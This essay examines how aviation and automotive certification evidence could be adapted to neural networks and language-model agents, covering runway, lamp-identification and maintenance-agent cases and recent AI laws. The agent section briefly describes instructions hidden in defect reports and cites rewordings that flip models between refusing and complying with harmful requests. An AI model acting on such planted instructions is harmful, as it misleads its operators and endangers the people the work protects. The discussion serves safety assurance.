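A large fleet can detect such a change quickly if it counts each version separately. If a ride averages eight miles, Waymo's fleet covers about 4 million miles a week. In four weeks, a version no better than the average US driver would be expected to injure about 12 people, while one that was 82% better would injure about two. The method is too slow for deaths. At 4 million miles a week, a version would need about 69 weeks without a death to reach 275 million miles, and the company would probably have replaced it by then. Even for injuries, the method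 can detect a change only after the public has been exposed to the new version.

Companies reduce this risk by replaying recorded situations in simulation before a release. This can show that an old mistake hasn't returned, but it is less useful for finding new ones. In late 2025, Waymo updated its software after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, but the school district reported further violations after the update.

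The US and the EU treat software updates differently, as they do new cars. An American manufacturer can update its whole fleet without first asking NHTSA. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles use an identification number to represent the software relevant to an approval. Draft UN guidance on AI in vehicles, which WP.29 discussed in 2023, recommends renewed certification before an update significantly changes certified functions.

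It is hard to say which changes to a neural network are significant. The reduction in Tesla's speed margin was easy to describe and approve. But if Tesla retrained the network, every weight could change while the system kept the same name, functions and speed limits. The 1.8 million kilometres behind the Dutch approval would then have been driven with a different network.

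## An equivalent standard of evidence for learned systems

Before approving Tesla's system, RDW had to decide whether it was at least as safe as the existing rules require. EASA faces a similar decision when a company uses a method other than DO-178C. Both decisions depend on what "equivalent" means when the evidence concerns a neural network.

Evidence for a learned system meets an equivalent standard if it gives a certification authority equally good reasons to believe the same things about the product as the evidence for conventional software does. The documents can't be the same, because nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. Nor can the standard be a matching measured failure rate, because nobody has measured one for certified flight software.

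### What the evidence is for

In *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, Holloway (2019) imagines an oracle that answers any question truthfully. An authority that could ask the oracle whether a product was fit for an aircraft would not need to know how the product was built. Real authorities have no oracle, so they examine the design and the process. If this is right, understanding a design is only a way to find out whether it is safe, and any equally reliable way would do as well.

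An authority has to find out whether a product has the FAA's three overarching properties. *Intent* means that the requirements correctly and completely record what the stakeholders need, so the altitude alert would lack it if nobody had written a requirement for a dead sensor. *Correctness* means that the product meets its requirements in all known normal and abnormal conditions, so an alert that came on at the fourth reading instead of the fifth would lack it. Line 5 puts *innocuity* in doubt, because no requirement calls for it and it could undermine the safety assessment. Holloway, who works at NASA, explains the properties in detail, but his explanation is not official guidance, and he concedes that nobody has conclusively shown them to be sufficient.

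Daw and Holloway argue in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the three properties only restate old principles, and they find the same aims in the rail and road standards. They also warn against substituting qualities such as robustness for the properties. How well a network must perform on new data belongs in the requirements, so it is part of intent. The tests that measure this performance are evidence of correctness. If nobody can list all the inputs, the applicant must also argue, under innocuity, that the system stays safe on inputs outside the tested range.

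| Purpose | Conventional evidence | Best available evidence for a network | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: the requirements are right | Reviews and the safety assessment | The same, plus requirements for the data and the operational design domain | Part of the specification exists only as labelled examples |
| Correctness on tested inputs | Tests written from requirements | Tests on held-out data, with a bound on the error rate | An explanation for each failed test |
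| Correctness on other inputs | Reviews of code against low-level requirements | Proof or a safety net for small networks, statistics for large ones | For large networks, a reason to expect that untested inputs will behave like tested ones |
| Innocuity: nothing harmful is there unasked | Tracing code back to requirements, structural coverage | Proof that a named input has no effect, or a monitor that limits the harm | The discovery of functions that nobody thought of |
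| All three after a change | Reading what changed and retesting what it affects | Repeating all the tests on the retrained network | The ability to say in advance what will change |

Nobody knows how reliable the conventional methods are, so it is hard to say when a replacement equals them. Engineers could find out by planting unwanted functions, like line 5, in ordinary programs and in networks, then giving both to teams that don't know what to look for. If one team found all 20 functions planted in code, that would show with 95% confidence that its methods find at least 86% of such functions (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A method for networks would have to do about as well. Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmaps in a similar way by planting false clues in training images, and the heatmaps did badly. Planted functions may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but the test would at least be the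 same for both technologies.

### The properties applied to a runway network

In an FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try to build an argument of this kind for the most critical level. Their hypothetical system keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds its own neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A conventional flight management computer combines the three estimates and steers through the autopilot. An input filter in front of each network is meant to reject images unlike the training data.

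An applicant would have to support the premises of the argument for each property with evidence. For intent, the requirements must be complete and verifiable, and the training data must suit the operating conditions. For correctness, the team must verify the network with data that the developers never used, once after training and again on the aircraft's computer.

Innocuity was the most difficult because its definition refers to "any part of the implementation", and nobody can divide a network into parts and say which of them the requirements call for. Paul and colleagues replace the search for unneeded parts with a search for harmful behaviour. The safety engineers list every way in which the network could contribute to a hazard, including a wrong answer on an ordinary image. Each item on the list needs a requirement that deals with it, either in the network's component or in the equipment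 that receives its output. If the list is complete and every requirement is met, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm.

This reasoning is valid, but the whole difficulty is now in making the list complete, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove. Unlike tracing and coverage, the list can reveal only problems that someone has already imagined. Listing effects instead of causes partly makes up for this. For example, "the network gives the wrong angle" covers errors caused by glare, tyre marks or anything else.

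The requirement for handling a wrong angle is less convincing. The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If two networks make the same mistake, the three don't all disagree, so the computer doesn't have to announce a failure. The networks could easily share a weakness. In tests, the study's example network had an average squared error four to six times as large at night as in other conditions, so three copies of it would all be least accurate on the same landing. In the version with no human supervisor, which the study also considers, an announcement would help only if other equipment could take over the steering.

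Paul and colleagues describe what an applicant would have to show, but they don't claim to have shown it. Their example network was trained on simulated images of a single runway, taken by one camera on the right wing. They leave open how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether a dataset is representative, and how to estimate a network's probability of failure. Their report is not FAA policy.

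An earlier study in the same programme looked at a level D network that monitors the health of a backup battery. According to Daw and Holloway, the study established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data weren't representative enough. One would expect the opposite from the runway case. The difference is probably because a level D failure can do little damage, so it is easier to show that the network is harmless than that it works.

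### Four rival standards

People disagree about what should replace the conventional evidence, but most favour one of four requirements: explaining the network, proving its behaviour, bounding its error rate, or confining its effects.

Explaining a network at the level of low-level requirements would mean describing it in enough detail that an engineer could write a program that behaves like it. The great advantage of such a description is that a reader can find things they weren't looking for. Engineers could also use it to predict how the network will treat an untested input and what a correction will change. Meeting any one of the other three demands would not make all of this possible.

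But researchers have produced such descriptions only for parts of small models performing simple tasks. A short description also may not always exist. A network that recognises pedestrians may depend on millions of weak regularities in how people look, and a faithful account of them might be as long as the list of weights and no easier to review. If so, strictly requiring an explanation would permanently exclude some networks that are safer than the people or programs they would replace.

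Proof avoids that problem because a property can be short even when the network is large. A proof covers every input in the stated range, including rare inputs that a test would miss and those an attacker would choose. Better tools may make the network's size less of an obstacle, but tasks that nobody can specify, such as recognising a red signal, will still have no property to prove.

A statistical bound needs only labelled examples, not an explanation or a formal property. It also measures how often the system fails, which is what matters to passengers. Levy and Perl propose a two-stage process for turning such a bound into a certificate. First, an authority publicly sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions. The developer then takes images that the network classifies correctly, alters each one at random within that range, and estimates how often the alterations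 would cause a mistake. On small collision avoidance networks, the estimates were within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

Having the authority set the pass mark is a good idea, since ISO/PAS 8800 leaves that choice to the developer. The numbers are a problem, however. Levy and Perl's example is automatic emergency braking, for which they adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Their method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of images n needed to keep the error in an estimated failure rate below t, with a probability of at least 1 − α:

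n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

For an error of one percentage point and 99% confidence, the sample size n is about 23,000, which is practical. For an error of 10⁻⁹, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Even if each image stood for an hour of driving and a computer tested a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl note that the sample size "is computable in advance" but don't compute it for their example. The method also starts only from images that the network gets right, so it doesn't count a pedestrian that the network misses in the original image.

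Confinement keeps the result tolerable whatever the network does. It works even against unintended functions that nobody has imagined, provided that the monitor can measure the danger independently and bring the system to a safe state. But it tends to weaken as people come to rely on the system. An operator who wants the network to handle more situations has to widen the limits, and eventually the monitor has to assess the same things as the network.

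The four demands are compatible unless an authority insists on only one. A bound on the error rate supports correctness and a monitor supports innocuity, so together they can provide evidence for two of the three properties without anyone understanding the network. Whether this combined evidence is as good as conventional evidence depends on the product.

### A network that recognises lamps

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a system that uses simple inputs to identify the device plugged into a port on an aircraft computer. The system passes a series of currents through the device and measures the voltages, which differ between LEDs of different colours. One network identifies the type of LED. Another compresses the measurements and reconstructs them, and a poor reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar device.

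The intended uses are cabin lighting at level D and emergency lighting at level A. If the system misidentified another device as an LED and drove it as one, it could start a fire, which the safety assessment rates as catastrophic. If it recognised nothing, the lights would fail, which would have no effect on safety for cabin lighting but would be hazardous for emergency lighting.

Much of the comparison table can be filled in for such a network. The main requirement is to accept the listed LEDs and reject everything else. Suppose, as a simplified hypothetical, that the system measures five voltages and stores each as one of 256 values. That gives 256⁵, or about 1.1 trillion, possible inputs. A computer that tested a million inputs per second could try them all in about 13 days.

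The team could compare every set of voltages that the network accepts with the range it measured for real LEDs. Accepting anything outside that range would be an unintended function, and the team would find it without having suspected it, a benefit that most networks lose. An unlisted device whose voltages match those of an LED would remain a danger. No examination of the network could reveal it, because the two devices produce identical inputs, and a conventional program reading the same voltages would have the same problem.

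Luettig and colleagues met EASA's requirements for the development process and then applied the overarching properties, which uncovered several reasons to doubt the argument. Daw and Holloway report that these included difficulty specifying the operating domain and judging how much the tests covered. Engineers can solve both problems for five voltages. For a network like this, evidence as strong as the conventional kind seems achievable even at level A, although EASA's limit would currently exclude the network from the emergency lighting.

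### A language model used as an agent

A large language model is a network trained to continue text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it choose actions, such as searching files or sending messages, and feeds the results back to it. An agent in an airline's maintenance office, for example, might read defect reports, order parts and schedule repairs. The evidence for the lamp network relied on four assumptions, none of which holds for this agent.

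| Assumption | Lamp network | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Five voltages with fixed limits | Any text that reaches it |
| Written specification | Accept the listed LEDs, reject everything else | General instructions, with no list of right answers |
| Frozen single function | One answer for each input | Many steps, with tools, documents and models that change |
| Simple fallback | Leave the port off and report a fault | Stopping, which doesn't undo what the agent has already done |

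A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible forms. Even without the nonsense, there are far too many to test or to divide into cells. The team could take a random sample of last year's defect reports and bound the agent's error rate on those. That bound would not cover reports in which someone hides an instruction to the agent, because an attacker looks for inputs that fail. Minor changes to wording or format can matter even without an attacker. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after such changes.

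Even if the airline kept the model's weights fixed, the agent could handle the same job differently each time, because its next step depends on everything it has read so far and many systems choose among possible continuations partly at random. Small error rates also add up. If the agent makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000, about 18% of 200-step jobs will contain at least one mistake, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

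Innocuity is also a much larger problem for the agent. Holloway explains that this property exists partly because companies reuse components and need only some of their functions. A language model is an extreme case because nearly all of its abilities fall outside the airline's requirements, and nobody has a list of them. The airline needs it to handle parts and schedules, but it can also write poetry, draft contracts and explain how to disable a warning system.

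Confinement is the most useful of the four demands here. Ordinary software can prevent the agent from spending more than €5,000 without a manager's approval and from signing off a repair. An engineer can review and test those limits as they would any other code. But a spending limit can't detect that the agent has ordered the wrong seal for a fuel pump, or has put off an urgent repair because it misread the report. Someone who understands the job has to check such decisions, and the airline bought the agent to avoid much of that work.

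*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* proposes improving the agent's written instructions instead of examining the model. People can review this text because it stays fixed even if the model's behaviour varies. The instructions should state what counts as success, how someone will check the results, and when the instructions expire. The expiry condition comes from DO-330, aviation's rules for software tools, under which a changed tool loses its approval unless the applicant shows which parts of the old evidence still apply. By analogy, instructions tested with one model would lapse when the provider replaced that model. A companion study found that 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold taken from the paper's own framework.

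Better instructions would help the airline, and the expiry rule addresses a real gap. But instructions are evidence only of what the model is meant to do. A conventional project begins with a complete set of requirements, and the developer must then show that the program meets them. The model may fail to follow an instruction never to defer a safety-critical repair, even if that instruction is clear, complete and up to date.

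### What general AI laws ask for

If the airline's agent only helps with office work, an aviation authority might never review it. The requirements for evidence about the model would then come mainly from general AI laws.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the companies that build on them, and for authorities that request it. According to the European Commission, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of required contents for the documentation, which includes the architecture, the number of parameters, what the model is designed to optimise for, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions.

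That list comes closer than anything else in these laws to requiring evidence about internal design. It covers decisions people made, such as how to train the model, which a reviewer can question. It doesn't require an account of what the trained weights compute, so a provider could complete every item without being able to explain any of the model's answers.

The Act's 2026 amendment took effect on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it delays the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, bans some additional uses, and expands the AI Office's enforcement powers. None of these changes requires more evidence about a model's internals. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has sole oversight of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. That should help, because one authority can see both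 the system and the model. The arrangement doesn't apply when knowledge of the training and the job is split between two companies, as when an airline builds an agent on another company's model.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendment, an AI system has a "safety function" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant solely for efficiency or convenience don't count. In aviation, the test is instead what would happen if the function failed, whatever its purpose. By that test, a scheduling agent bought for efficiency could still matter to safety if it postponed the wrong repair.

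American states focus on the developer's conduct. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the three main laws.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Main evidence required | Evidence about internal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force, as amended in July | Technical documentation, plus evaluations and incident reports for systemic risk | Design choices and their rationale, but not the learned computation |
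| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | None among these duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | None among these duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | None among these duties |

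The Illinois audits come closest to the independent checking that aviation and rail require. Aviation auditors check against objectives agreed in advance, whereas an audit of a safety framework checks against commitments the developer chose for itself. Such an audit can show that a company kept its commitments even if they were weak.

### Whether such standards suit general systems

There are serious reasons not to use aviation as a template at all. Its methods assume that someone can state the product's function, that the product changes slowly, and that the authority has time to study it. A language model has no single function, and its provider may replace it within months. A law that required traced low-level requirements for every model would in effect ban current language models, because none of them could comply.

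A weaker requirement might also do harm by rewarding work that produces documents instead of safety. A developer could spend a year certifying a model's robustness to random typing errors, because that is measurable, and neglect deliberate misuse. Levy and Perl's method excludes deliberate attacks by design. It also has trouble with typing errors, because the model's scores often fail a statistical test that the certificate depends on.

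Daw and Holloway's account of the overarching properties answers part of this objection. Checklists work when an industry already agrees on what to check. For a new technology, they expect the applicant to propose and defend both the objectives and the evidence. This requires more judgement from the authority, but it doesn't assume that the product has low-level requirements or changes slowly.

Holloway describes approval as a decision to use a particular product on a particular aircraft, so the evidence has to fit that use. Under the same approach, the evidence required for the maintenance agent would depend on what it is allowed to do. If it only drafts orders that a mechanic reads, a modest test and an access limit may be enough. If it can release an aircraft for flight, the airline would need evidence that nobody can currently produce about the agent, and the authority could refuse that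 use without banning the model.

Judging each use separately misses harm from unapproved uses. Someone who asks a general model for help attacking a power grid won't apply to an authority or define an operating domain. In such cases the developer can control only the model and access to it, so the evidence has to cover what the model will do for anyone who tries to misuse it. Aviation certification offers little help here, because it deals mainly with errors and failures, and an aircraft's software doesn't take requests from the public.
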